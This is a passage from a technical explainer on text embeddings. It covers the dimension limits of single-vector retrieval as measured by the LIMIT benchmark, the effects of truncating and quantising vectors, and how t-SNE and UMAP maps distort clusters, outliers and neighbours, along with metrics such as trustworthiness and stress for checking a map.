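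With the sigmoid loss, the number of dimensions needed stayed close to the theoretical minimum of five for collections of up to 240 documents. The InfoNCE experiment needed 29 dimensions for 240 documents. The sigmoid loss also produced larger margins at the same vector length. The original curve therefore mostly reflects the limits of one training method. Neither experiment tests whether a model can work out the right vectors from text.

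### LIMIT

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short invented profiles. Each lists fewer than 50 things a person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza and sports cars. Each of the 1,000 queries has the form "Who likes X?" and has exactly two correct profiles. All the answers come from the same 46 profiles, which form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles.

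The table gives recall, the percentage of right answers that appear among the top results. The first six systems are single-vector models. BM25 is a keyword method that gives more weight to rare words. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which stores a vector for every token. It matches each token of the query to the most similar token in the document and adds up those similarities.

| System | Dimensions | Top 2 of 50,000 | Top 100 of 50,000 | Top 2 of 46 |
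| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic L | 1,024 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | many vectors | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | one per word | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

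Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every query correctly when given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries together. BM25's advantage depends on exact wording. When the researchers replaced the items in the small version's profiles with synonyms, such as *spectacles* for *glasses*, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and it did worse than most single-vector models. Qwen3's score fell by 38.9%.

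LIMIT shows that these models fail at an easy task, but it is weak evidence that they fail because they have too few dimensions. Weller and colleagues point out that 12 dimensions were enough for 46 documents in the experiment without text. Recall rises with vector length in their results, but they shortened most vectors by cutting off coordinates, which also harms models not trained for truncation. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a way to separate the two effects by making vector length a controlled variable.

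A crude model could solve nearly all of LIMIT with 4,096 dimensions. It would assign each liked thing a random unit vector and represent each person by the sum of the vectors for the 50 things they like, rescaled to length one. The cosine between a query and a person who likes that thing would then be about 1 ÷ √50 = 0.14. For everyone else it would be about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.016, so the highest score among 50,000 wrong answers would be only about 0.06. Like BM25, this model would treat synonyms as unrelated. A model that places related things close together also raises the scores of people who like something similar to the thing in the query, and LIMIT counts those people as wrong answers.

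### What training finds

Weller and colleagues trained an embedding model on questions like those in LIMIT, but about other things that people like. This raised recall in the top ten on LIMIT from almost nothing to at most 2.8%. Training on the test questions themselves raised it to over 98%, even with 32 dimensions, so the model could store the answers even though it hadn't learned a general way to find them.

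*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Mihir Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the number of dimensions alone can't explain the failures. It attributes much of the problem to unfamiliar data and to a mismatch between what the model treats as similar and what the task treats as relevant. The paper reports that further training can raise recall substantially, but that single-vector models still did much worse than multi-vector ones.

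Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the document vectors from the model that embeds queries. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, searched directly for a vector that ranks the relevant documents first. Such a vector q must satisfy

q · (relevant document − irrelevant document) > 0

for every pairing of a relevant document with an irrelevant one. On nearly all of 20 data sets, these ideal queries found at least 95% of the right documents, even with 768-dimensional vectors from DistilBERT, a small language model. Actual query encoders rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%. On LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training queries perfectly but had a recall of only 6.8% on new ones. A multi-vector model with similar training reached 99.8%.

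The 95% figure is weak evidence of the quality of the document vectors. Suppose the vectors were random directions in 768 dimensions, unrelated to the texts. The sum of two documents' vectors would score about 1 with each of those documents. The highest score among 50,000 others would be about 0.2, so this query would retrieve the pair perfectly. The experiment shows that the space has enough dimensions for suitable query vectors to exist, but a useful system also has to find them without already knowing which documents to retrieve.

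Wikum and colleagues prove that learning to find the right documents can be hard even when a small network could find them perfectly. In their artificial task, the right documents depend on whether certain groups of keywords appear an odd or even number of times. Any method that learns only from averages over the training data needs exponentially many averages to learn this task. However, a method that solves equations from individual examples can learn it easily, and real searches seldom depend on odd and even counts.

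Some tasks do need very long single vectors. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, construct relevance tables that require exponentially large single vectors but only polynomial-size multi-vector embeddings. On ANDOR, the benchmark they built from these tables, single-vector models did poorly and barely improved with training, while multi-vector models improved substantially.

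### Preferences and links

Similar limits apply to models of preference that place people and options in one space and assume that each person prefers closer options. Suppose options A, B and C lie on a line in that order. Nobody can rank B last, because either A or C is always farther away, so only four of the six possible rankings can occur.

In a plane, the points equally far from two options form a line, and a person's ranking depends on which side of each line they are on. Ten options give 45 such lines, which divide the plane into at most 916 regions, so the model can represent at most 916 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. Representing every ranking of n options takes n − 1 dimensions, though real people may hold only a few of those rankings.

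Link prediction fills in missing facts in a network, such as which actors appeared in a film. Many of its models combine the film and the relation into one vector and score every actor by a dot product with it, so the sign rank limits them too. The guarantee that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough when each query has at most k answers is useful for the cast of a film, but much less useful for a question such as who was born in London, which has many thousands of answers.

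### Shortening vectors on purpose

Developers often shorten vectors to save memory and time. The table shows the storage needed for ten million documents, with and without quantisation, which stores each number in fewer bits.

| Coordinates | Bits per coordinate | Bytes per document | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,072 | 32 | 12,288 | 123 GB |
| 768 | 32 | 3,072 | 31 GB |
| 3,072 | 8 | 3,072 | 31 GB |
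| 768 | 8 | 768 | 7.7 GB |
| 3,072 | 1 | 384 | 3.8 GB |

The simplest way to drop dimensions is truncation, which keeps only the first coordinates. Matryoshka training prepares a model for this. It computes the training loss several times, for example on the first 768 coordinates, the first 1,536 and all 3,072, and minimises the sum. The first 768 coordinates then have to work as an embedding by themselves, so the most useful information moves to the front.

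Weller and colleagues also tested truncated vectors on the 46 profiles, where guessing would give a top-ten recall of 22%. Gemini Embedding, which had Matryoshka training, fell from 72.4% recall with all 3,072 coordinates to 67.5% with 768 and 46.9% with 256. E5-Mistral, which had no Matryoshka training, fell from 68.1% to 60.5% when its vectors were cut to a quarter of their length.

More ordinary tasks can tolerate larger cuts in dimension. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that performance dropped only very slightly when they kept the first quarter of the coordinates. For classification and clustering, the loss was still very small when they kept less than 0.5% of the coordinates.

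A developer can shorten vectors from any model with PCA by keeping the first few hundred components instead of two. The developer has to apply the same projection to every query, and PCA can discard a small difference that matters, as in the earlier fraud report example. Random projection needs no sample of the data but is less efficient. For two unrelated vectors of length one, a random projection to 256 dimensions changes the dot product by about 1 ÷ √256 = 0.06. With 1,024 dimensions, the error is about 0.03.

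The most extreme form of quantisation keeps only the sign of each coordinate. After a random rotation, the share of signs that differ between two vectors is on average the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. At 60 degrees, about a third of the signs differ. With 3,072 signs, the estimated angle is typically within about 1.5 degrees of the true one.

Vectors can be stored with fewer bits when the margin is larger. Bangachev and colleagues prove that, in d dimensions, (1 + 8/m)^d different vectors are enough to keep at least half of a margin m. For a margin of 0.1, storing each vector then takes about 6.3 bits per dimension.

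### Why search survives the cuts

Suppose a model spreads its information evenly over 1,024 coordinates, and we delete a random half of them. Every Euclidean distance shrinks by about 29%, because half of each squared distance disappears. As with a random plane, the ranking can change only because some distances shrink more than others.

If we rescale the shortened vectors to length one, a cosine of 0.8 changes by about 0.01 and a cosine of 0.3 by about 0.03, so a relevant document at 0.8 will stay ahead of an irrelevant one at 0.3. Documents at 0.80 and 0.79 could easily swap places, but if both are relevant, the swap won't change the score on a benchmark that counts relevant documents in the top ten.

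In 2025, Sotaro Takeshita and colleagues randomly deleted coordinates from the embeddings of six text encoders and tested them on 26 tasks. Removing half of the coordinates lowered retrieval and classification scores by less than 10%. Many individual coordinates had made results worse, so deleting them partly made up for losing useful ones. Random deletion would have a less predictable effect on an embedding with a few dominant coordinates, such as GPT-2's, because the effect would depend on whether those few were deleted.

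Larger collections need longer vectors because they contain more documents that could overtake the right one by chance. *AdaWidth* (2026) models the probability of such a failure as proportional to

N^α × exp(−γ × m),

where N is the number of documents, m is the number of coordinates kept, and α and γ depend on the data and the model. If α = 1 and γ = 0.05, a collection ten times as large needs ln(10) ÷ 0.05, or about 46, more coordinates to keep the same failure rate. The paper's method moves useful information to the earlier coordinates without changing the full-length results. This increases γ, so the required length grows more slowly.

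Average scores can hide many changes in individual results. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) reduces the precision of the query encoder's weights, the numbers inside the network, and leaves the stored document vectors unchanged. The top result changed for 18.9% to 53.6% of queries, depending on the data set. This affects programs that use only the first result, though some of the new results may have been just as good.

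## How t-SNE and UMAP place points on a map

Like search systems, t-SNE and UMAP prioritise nearest neighbours. They are designed to keep each item's neighbours close on the map, even if this distorts longer distances. PCA calculates an item's position directly from its coordinates, whereas t-SNE and UMAP start with a rough arrangement of points and adjust it in small steps until it stops improving.

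### From distances to probabilities

The full name of t-SNE is t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, and it comes from van der Maaten and Hinton's *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). Its first step replaces distances with probabilities. Imagine drawing a neighbour for item i at random, with closer items more likely. The probability of drawing item j is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² ÷ 2σᵢ²) ÷ sum of exp(−dᵢₖ² ÷ 2σᵢ²) over all other items k,

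where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two items in the embedding and σᵢ is the width of a Gaussian curve centred on item i. The user controls the width through a setting called perplexity, defined as

perplexity = 2^H, with H = −sum of p(j|i) × log₂ p(j|i).

If k items have equal probability and the rest have zero, the perplexity is k, so perplexity acts as an effective number of neighbours. The table shows an item with three others at distances 1, 2 and 3.

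| Width σ | Probability at distance 1 | At distance 2 | At distance 3 | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 2.8 |

For a perplexity of 2, the program would search between these widths and settle on about 1.16. It does this separately for every item, so items in dense regions get narrow curves and items in sparse regions get wide ones. The probabilities therefore hardly reflect how spread out a cluster is. If one cluster is a copy of another at ten times the size, its widths are ten times as large but its probabilities are the same, as long as other clusters are too far away to affect them. So a cluster's size on the map is a poor guide to its size in the embedding.

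Finally, t-SNE combines each pair's two conditional probabilities into one number, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) ÷ 2n, where n is the number of items.

### The crowding problem

Suppose 10,240 items are spread evenly within 2 units of a given item in a ten-dimensional space. Volume grows with the tenth power of distance, so only one in 1,024 of them, or ten items, lie within 1 unit. On a map of even density where those ten fill a circle of radius 1, all 10,240 fill a circle of radius √1,024 = 32. The outermost items, which are 2 units away in the original space, therefore appear 16 times too far away.

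Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem. An earlier method, SNE, also used a Gaussian curve for distances on the map, so pairs placed too far apart attracted each other slightly. These weak attractions were so numerous that they squeezed the map together and closed the gaps between clusters.

t-SNE solves this with a curve that falls off more slowly, from Student's t-distribution. Two points at distance D on the map have the weight

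w = 1 ÷ (1 + D²),

and their map probability q is w divided by the sum of the weights of all pairs. The table compares the two curves, with 2σ² = 1 and without dividing by the sums.

| Distance in the embedding | Gaussian weight | Map distance with the same weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 90 |

Short distances hardly change, while moderate ones stretch greatly. This gives clusters room to separate, but it also makes the width of a gap on the map depend heavily on the choice of curve.

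### Attraction and repulsion

t-SNE looks for the arrangement with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

loss = sum of p × ln(p ÷ q) over all pairs.

The loss penalises separating close neighbours more than placing distant points together. Suppose a pair of close neighbours has p = 0.01, but the map separates them so that q = 0.0001. If all other pairs keep their correct proportions, this missing neighbour gives a loss of 0.036. Swapping the two values gives a false neighbour, a distant pair that the map places close together, and the loss is 0.0095. A false neighbour raises the loss only by taking probability from other pairs, so it can't add much more than its own q. The loss from a missing neighbour grows without limit as q approaches zero. If the smaller value in both cases is 0.00000001 instead of 0.0001, the missing neighbour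 adds nearly 13 times as much to the loss as the false one. The map with the lowest loss may therefore contain many false neighbours.

To reduce the loss, t-SNE moves each point according to the forces from all the others. Apart from a constant, the force between two points is

(p − q) × D ÷ (1 + D²).

The part with p pulls the two points together and the part with q pushes them apart. The factor D ÷ (1 + D²) is 0.5 at a distance of 1 but only 0.01 at a distance of 100. Two neighbours that start on opposite sides of the map therefore barely attract each other, even though their separation adds a lot to the error the program is trying to reduce. The program can easily stop at a local minimum, an arrangement that no small movement improves even though a better one exists.

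### Settings that change the map

Perplexity typically ranges from 5 to 50. A low value makes the map depend on each item's few closest neighbours, while a high value makes it depend on broader groups. De Bodt and colleagues compare changing the perplexity to refocusing a microscope and advise trying several values.

The starting positions matter because of the local minima. The original method scattered the points at random near the centre, so two runs could give different maps. Newer software usually starts from a layout that preserves some of the large-scale arrangement, such as a PCA map. Even so, de Bodt and colleagues warn that distances between clusters on the finished map don't indicate distances between them in the embedding.

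t-SNE may have infinitely many possible stopping points. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) treat the data as a continuous cloud with the same density in every direction from a centre. Assuming two conjectures they have not yet proved, they find infinitely many distinct arrangements in which all the forces cancel, some of which contain false clusters. They also reproduce examples in which a map with a lower loss shows the clusters less well, so it isn't safe to run t-SNE many times and simply keep the result with the lowest loss.

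Early exaggeration multiplies all attractions by a constant, usually 12, during the first part of the run. This helps neighbours that start far apart move together before repulsion from other points keeps them separated. This phase behaves much like spectral clustering, which groups items by how strongly a network of neighbours connects them. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) explain in *Cluster and then Embed* that false clusters can form if early exaggeration runs too long on data with only weak clusters.

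### UMAP's graph

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville introduced in 2018, starts with a graph that links each item to its k nearest neighbours, 15 by default. Zhang, Ding and Jin (2026) set out the steps in *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods*. The link from item i to its neighbour j has the weight

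exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) ÷ σᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always has a weight of 1. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the item's k weights add up to log₂ k, or 3.9 for 15 neighbours. If the two directions of a link have weights a and b, the combined weight is a + b − ab. For example, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9. Pairs without a link have a weight of 0.

On the map, the weight v of a pair falls with distance along a curve similar to that of t-SNE. The user can adjust this curve with a setting called min_dist, which controls how tightly linked points may pack together. UMAP's published loss adds up, over all pairs,

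−w × ln v − (1 − w) × ln(1 − v),

where w is now the pair's weight in the graph. The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes points apart. Most pairs have no link, so they should repel each other at full strength.

### The loss that UMAP actually optimises

Computing every repulsion would take too long, so UMAP samples them. Each time it pulls two linked points together, it pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen points, five by default. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated the average effect. In place of 1 − w, the repulsion has the weight

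(dᵢ + dⱼ) × m ÷ 2n,

where dᵢ here is the sum of item i's link weights, m is the number of random points per pull and n is the number of items. With 10,000 items and the default settings, this is about 3.9 × 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.002. The loss for a pair becomes −w × ln v − 0.002 × ln(1 − v), which is lowest at v = w ÷ (w + 0.002). A link of weight 1 then has a target of 0.998 on the map, and a link of weight 0.1 has a target of 0.98. UMAP computes its link weights carefully, but in practice it matters little how strong a link is, only whether there is one.

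Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on cells from the worm *C. elegans* by reversing the link weights, so that each cell's farthest listed neighbour counted most. The map looked much the same, if anything slightly better. They also gave UMAP 1,000 points that already formed a ring in a plane, and started the layout from their original positions. UMAP narrowed the band of the ring until the band was nearly a line. Some thin strands on UMAP maps may therefore come from the method rather than the data.

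The sampling error also makes the method useful, because a program that minimised the published loss would scatter the points. For the ring, that loss was about 70,000 for UMAP's map and 63,000 for a layout with all the points extremely far apart.

De Bodt and colleagues say the main difference between t-SNE and UMAP is the strength of attraction. UMAP's attraction is stronger relative to its repulsion, so it makes tighter clusters. Raising the attraction in t-SNE makes its maps more like UMAP's. In 2021, Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman attributed UMAP's reputation for better large-scale layouts to its starting positions, which come from the neighbour graph. They showed that t-SNE captures more of the large-scale structure when it starts in a similar way.

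### Adding a constant to every squared distance

t-SNE's input probabilities don't change if the same number is added to all squared distances. For a constant C,

exp(−(d² + C) ÷ 2σ²) = exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²) × exp(−C ÷ 2σ²).

The last factor is the same for all of an item's neighbours, so it cancels when t-SNE divides by the sum. The probabilities and perplexity at each width therefore stay the same, and t-SNE chooses the same width as before.

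Take three items with A and B 1 unit apart and C 2 units from both. The squared distances are 1, 4 and 4. With σ = 1, the probability of drawing B as A's neighbour is

e^(−0.5) ÷ (e^(−0.5) + e^(−2)) = 0.82.

Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101, 104 and 104. The probability becomes e^(−50.5) ÷ (e^(−50.5) + e^(−52)), which is still 0.82. But the distances are now 10.05, 10.20 and 10.20. The ratio of the longest to the shortest has fallen from 2 to 1.015, so the three items are almost equally far apart. A map that places A and B 1 unit apart and C 1.95 units from both reproduces the probabilities exactly for both sets of data.

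For any set of points, there is another set whose squared distances are all larger by 100. Moving each item √50 ≈ 7.07 units along its own new axis produces such a set. Any two items then differ by 7.07 on two new axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

Random noise spread over very many dimensions has nearly the same effect, since it adds almost the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE can therefore find clusters even when noise makes all distances nearly equal, which is often what a user wants, but the map doesn't show how much of each distance the clusters account for.

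### Impostor data

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, turn this property into theorems. They mostly measure clusters by the silhouette score. For one item, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The item's score is

(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b),

and the data set's score is the average over all items. It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the clusters are hardly separated. An item alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. If A and B form one cluster and C another, A and B each score (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and the average is 0.33. Adding 100 to the squared distances reduces the average to 0.01.

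Their first theorem extends this result to any data set with a well-defined silhouette score. For any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an impostor data set whose score is that fraction of the original's, but which has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. The possible maps are all the arrangements in which the forces cancel. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

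Bergam and colleagues tested t-SNE on a standard set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They made a second data set by shrinking all the squared distances between cells, adding 1 to each, and calculating points with the resulting distances. The two t-SNE maps were hard to tell apart, although the clusters in the second data set were far weaker. Many analysts run PCA before t-SNE, and the two data sets are then no longer exactly equivalent for t-SNE. But in a separate test on two simulated clusters, data sets with very different silhouette scores produced similar maps even after PCA.

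The impostor data set preserves the order of all distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours as in the original. Clusters defined by neighbour lists are therefore the same in both data sets, and a t-SNE map that shows them is correct. The theorem proves that a map can't show how well separated clusters are, but not that t-SNE creates clusters that aren't in the data.

### Similar data, different maps

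The same method can also produce data sets that have nearly identical distances but completely different maps. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce from a given number of points, we can shrink the squared distances in the data behind each map and then add 1 to them. t-SNE can still produce both maps, but all distances in both data sets are now close to 1. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at equal distances and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. t-SNE drew very different pictures depending on which changes they made.

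Such tiny changes matter because of perplexity. At a perplexity of 30, for example, t-SNE has to give every item about 30 effective neighbours, even if all the others are almost equally far away. It does this by narrowing the Gaussian curve until small differences in distance decide which items those are. Random data in hundreds of dimensions can have distances this similar, though distances between text embeddings probably vary more. The researchers also designed their changes to produce particular pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary measurement error would have the same effect.

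### A single added point

In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When the researchers added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, but a PCA map hardly changed. The effect persisted with 5,000 points.

The added point is an extreme hub, the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, two points in the same cluster are about √4,000 = 63 apart, but the mean is only about √2,000 = 45 from each of them. At a perplexity of 30, the added point gets about half of each point's probability. The Gaussian curves also have to widen to give other points any probability, which blurs the difference between the two clusters.

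At a perplexity of 1, t-SNE gives all of an item's probability to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can then lose all information about the data's cluster structure. They construct one data set with no clusters and another with a silhouette score of at least 0.42. Once they add a point at the mean of each data set, t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps for both.

UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several added points could still change the shapes of its clusters considerably. Real collections can contain items like these points, such as a document that mixes the topics of all the others. To imitate such items, the researchers added 220 points to the embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Each point was an average of a cluster centre and ten random articles. Adding them roughly halved the silhouette score of the topics on the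 t-SNE map.

### Hidden outliers

An outlier is an item far from all the others. Its probabilities p(j|i) add up to 1 however far away it is, because t-SNE widens its curve until the outlier has enough neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton averaged the two directions partly because an outlier would otherwise have almost no influence on the loss, and its position on the map would be nearly arbitrary. Averaging gives every item a total probability of at least 1 ÷ 2n, which pulls the outlier towards the rest.

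Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the gap between it and the other points by the largest distance among those others (or by 1 if that distance is less than 1). They prove that no final t-SNE map of a large data set can show an outlier with a value above about 3.27, even if its value in the original data is a million. Farther out, attraction would exceed repulsion and pull the point back. In their experiments, the value on the map rarely exceeded 0.2, and some outliers landed in the middle of the other points.

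They also mapped 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other transactions, while t-SNE mixed them in. Far-off points add a lot of variance, so PCA tends to keep the directions that separate them, unlike in the earlier example of fraud reports. Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles left the topic clusters on the t-SNE map intact, because t-SNE placed the outliers among them. UMAP also hides outliers and tends to put them deeper inside clusters than t-SNE does.

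### When the best map is a tiny dot

If more than three items are all equally far apart, the two-dimensional map with the lowest possible loss is useless because it puts every point on the same spot. All the values of p are equal, so a perfect map needs equal values of q, and more than three points in a plane can have those only if they coincide. The same happens to any data if the perplexity is at least n − 1, because t-SNE then gives all pairs the same probability.

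Li and Mossel prove a similar result for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are nearly the same distance apart. They assume one fixed width σ for all items and a number of points that grows with the number of dimensions, but more slowly than exponentially. In the best possible map, all but a small fraction r of the points lie within a circle of radius r, and all lie within a somewhat larger circle with radius proportional to √r. Both circles shrink towards zero radius as the number of dimensions grows. Plotting software would enlarge this cluster to fill the page, but the limit on false neighbours from the section on dropping dimensions would still apply, so most points would sit beside unrelated ones.

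The shrinking is slow as the number of dimensions, d, increases. The theorem requires r to be larger than about d^(−1/6), which is still 0.15 when d is 100,000. Real t-SNE also adjusts the widths to the perplexity, which exaggerates small differences and counteracts the collapse. Li and Mossel ran it with a perplexity of 30 on 1,000 random points from spheres of various dimensions. In two and three dimensions, neighbours mostly stayed together. In five, many distant points became neighbours on the map, and in 20 the result was even worse. The 20-dimensional points shrank together during early exaggeration but spread out again afterwards. The final map became much smaller only in 100,000 dimensions.

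Haridas and Murray prove that placing all the points on exactly the same spot isn't a local minimum in their setting. This is compatible with Li and Mossel's result, because Li and Mossel's random points aren't exactly equidistant and the best map of those points is a small dot with some width.

### When clusters are sure to appear

Earlier proofs were more encouraging. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, show that well-separated clusters contract during early exaggeration, and argue informally that they also end up apart. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, prove that clusters separate when distances within each cluster are nearly equal and distances between clusters are sufficiently larger.

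The condition in these proofs can hold even for clusters that are hard to see in the raw distances. If the clusters are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d dimensions, their centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic terms. For 768 dimensions, d^(1/4) is 5.3, whereas two points in the same cluster are typically 39 apart. But long or curved clusters can fail the condition even when clear gaps separate them. The proofs also assume that the attraction is multiplied by a factor proportional to the number of points, instead of by 12, and they describe the map at the end of early exaggeration, not the finished one.

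All of this is consistent with the work of Bergam and colleagues. Under the earlier theorems, data with well-separated clusters produce a map with separate clusters. The impostors show that the reverse inference fails, since a map with widely separated clusters can come from data in which the clusters are barely separated. Similarly, a guarantee for clean data does not apply to the same data after someone adds a point at the mean.

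Li and Mossel's theorem seems harder to reconcile with the guarantees. They discuss random points on a sphere after removing a band around the equator, which leaves two caps. Their own theorem applies to these points, and they expect the guarantee for clusters to apply as well. They suggest three explanations:

- The best map is a tiny dot that contains two separate clusters, with the neighbours scrambled inside each.
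- Early exaggeration separates the caps, and later steps undo the separation.
- t-SNE stops at a local minimum that shows the caps, while the map with the lowest loss does not.

Their test with 1,000 points in 20 dimensions mostly supports the first explanation. The finished map showed the two caps as separate clusters, but the positions within each cluster were almost meaningless. If the points were documents, a reader could trust the division into two groups but not the neighbours of a particular document.

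### Clustering first or changing the distance

t-SNE groups the points and positions the groups in a single process, which makes its errors hard to trace. Coda and colleagues separate the steps. Their method first clusters the original data, then makes a map of each cluster by itself, and finally arranges these small maps by moving, rotating or reflecting them without changing their shapes. A user can choose a familiar method such as PCA for the small maps, and can multiply all distances between clusters by a known factor to make room.

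In a test on ten equidistant clusters in ten dimensions, the clusters formed a ring with a radius of 4.40 when no extra spacing was added. Each cluster was about 7.32 wide, so the ring had room for only about four (2π × 4.40 ÷ 7.32), and the clusters overlapped. Doubling the distances between them removed nearly all the overlap. The result looked much like a t-SNE map, but the amount of stretching was known. The map still depends on the initial clustering. If the clustering method splits a continuous group in two, the map will show two groups.

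*EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025) changes the distances between items before making the map. It links nearby items in a graph and computes the curvature of each link, which is 1 if the two ends have the same neighbours and −2 if their neighbourhoods are completely unconnected. Links with low curvature often join separate clusters by accident, so the method lengthens them. When its strength setting is 3, a link of curvature 1 keeps its length, one of curvature 0 becomes twice as long and one of curvature −1 becomes 21 times as long. The new distance between two items is the length of the shortest path between them through the graph, up to a constant factor.

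Saidi and colleagues prove that this extends the earlier guarantee to clusters of many more shapes, assuming a particular model of noise. Within a cluster, the new distance is very likely no longer than the shortest path along the surface the data lie on. Between clusters, it very likely exceeds a minimum that depends on the strength setting. That minimum is 0.86 times the smallest gap between clusters at a strength of 3, and 3.7 times that gap at a strength of 6. The user's choice of strength therefore partly determines how far apart the clusters appear, so the space between them on an EmbedOR map measures distance no better than it does on a t-SNE map.

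## How far maps distort real data, and how to check one

The theorems about t-SNE and UMAP prove that a map can mislead, but they don't give the number of errors on a particular map. Analysts estimate the errors by comparing the map with the original vectors. They can use several measures, and which of two maps scores better can depend on the measure.

### Scoring two maps of the same data

Suppose a collection has three recipes and three tax forms, each with a vector of two numbers. Both maps in the table place the documents on a line, which keeps the arithmetic short. Map 1 keeps the first coordinate and drops the second. Map 2 moves the recipes and tax forms farther apart, as t-SNE tends to do.

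| Document | Vector | Position on map 1 | Position on map 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (recipe) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B (recipe) | (4, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| C (recipe) | (9, 0) | 9 | 3 |
| D (tax form) | (1, 6) | 1 | 10 |
| E (tax form) | (6, 6) | 6 | 11 |
| F (tax form) | (10, 6) | 10 | 13 |

Neighbour recall is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours in the original space that are still among its k nearest on the map, averaged over all items. In the original space, A's nearest neighbour is B, 4 units away, but on map 1 it is D. None of the six documents has the same nearest neighbour on map 1 as in the original space, and four do on map 2, so recall at k = 1 is 0 for map 1 and 4/6 for map 2.

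Neighbour class accuracy is the share of items whose label, here "recipe" or "tax form", matches the most common label among their k nearest neighbours on the map. A map can score well even if it changes an item's neighbours, as long as the new ones have the same label. On map 2, B's nearest neighbour changes from A to C, but A and C are both recipes.

Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, and the penalty grows with how far down the original list of neighbours they were. For each item, rank all the others from nearest to farthest in the original space. Every map neighbour that isn't among the first k has some later rank r, and

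trustworthiness = 1 − 2 ÷ (n × k × (2n − 3k − 1)) × sum of (r − k),

where n is the number of items. The factor in front makes the worst possible score 0, as long as k is less than half of n. On map 1, B's neighbour is E, the third-nearest document to B in the original space, so it adds 3 − 1 = 2. The six documents together add 8, and the factor is 2 ÷ (6 × 1 × 8) = 1/24, so the trustworthiness is 1 − 8/24 = 0.67.

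Continuity penalises missing neighbours. The formula is the same, except that the sum runs over points that are neighbours in the original data but not on the map, and r is each point's rank on the map.

Stress ignores neighbours and compares distances over all pairs:

stress = sum of (original distance − map distance)² ÷ sum of (original distance)².

Some researchers take the square root, which doesn't change how the maps rank. Lower values are better for stress, and higher values are better for the other four measures.

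| Measure | Map 1 | Map 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour recall | 0% | 67% |
| Neighbour class accuracy | 0% | 100% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Continuity | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Stress | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Map 1 preserves distances better, but it places every document next to one of a different kind. Map 2 preserves neighbours and groups better, but it shows the gap between B and C as 1 instead of 5.

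A map on which every nearest neighbour is wrong can still have a trustworthiness of 0.67, which looks respectable. In a large collection, even a random map scores about 0.5, because a randomly chosen neighbour is on average halfway down the list. Trustworthiness also barely penalises small displacements. If all ten map neighbours of every item in a collection of 10,000 are wrong, but their average rank in the original data is 110, the score is still 0.99. Recall penalises small displacements too heavily, because it counts a neighbour that slips from tenth to eleventh place as lost, and this happens easily when distances are nearly equal.

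### Enlarging a map changes its stress

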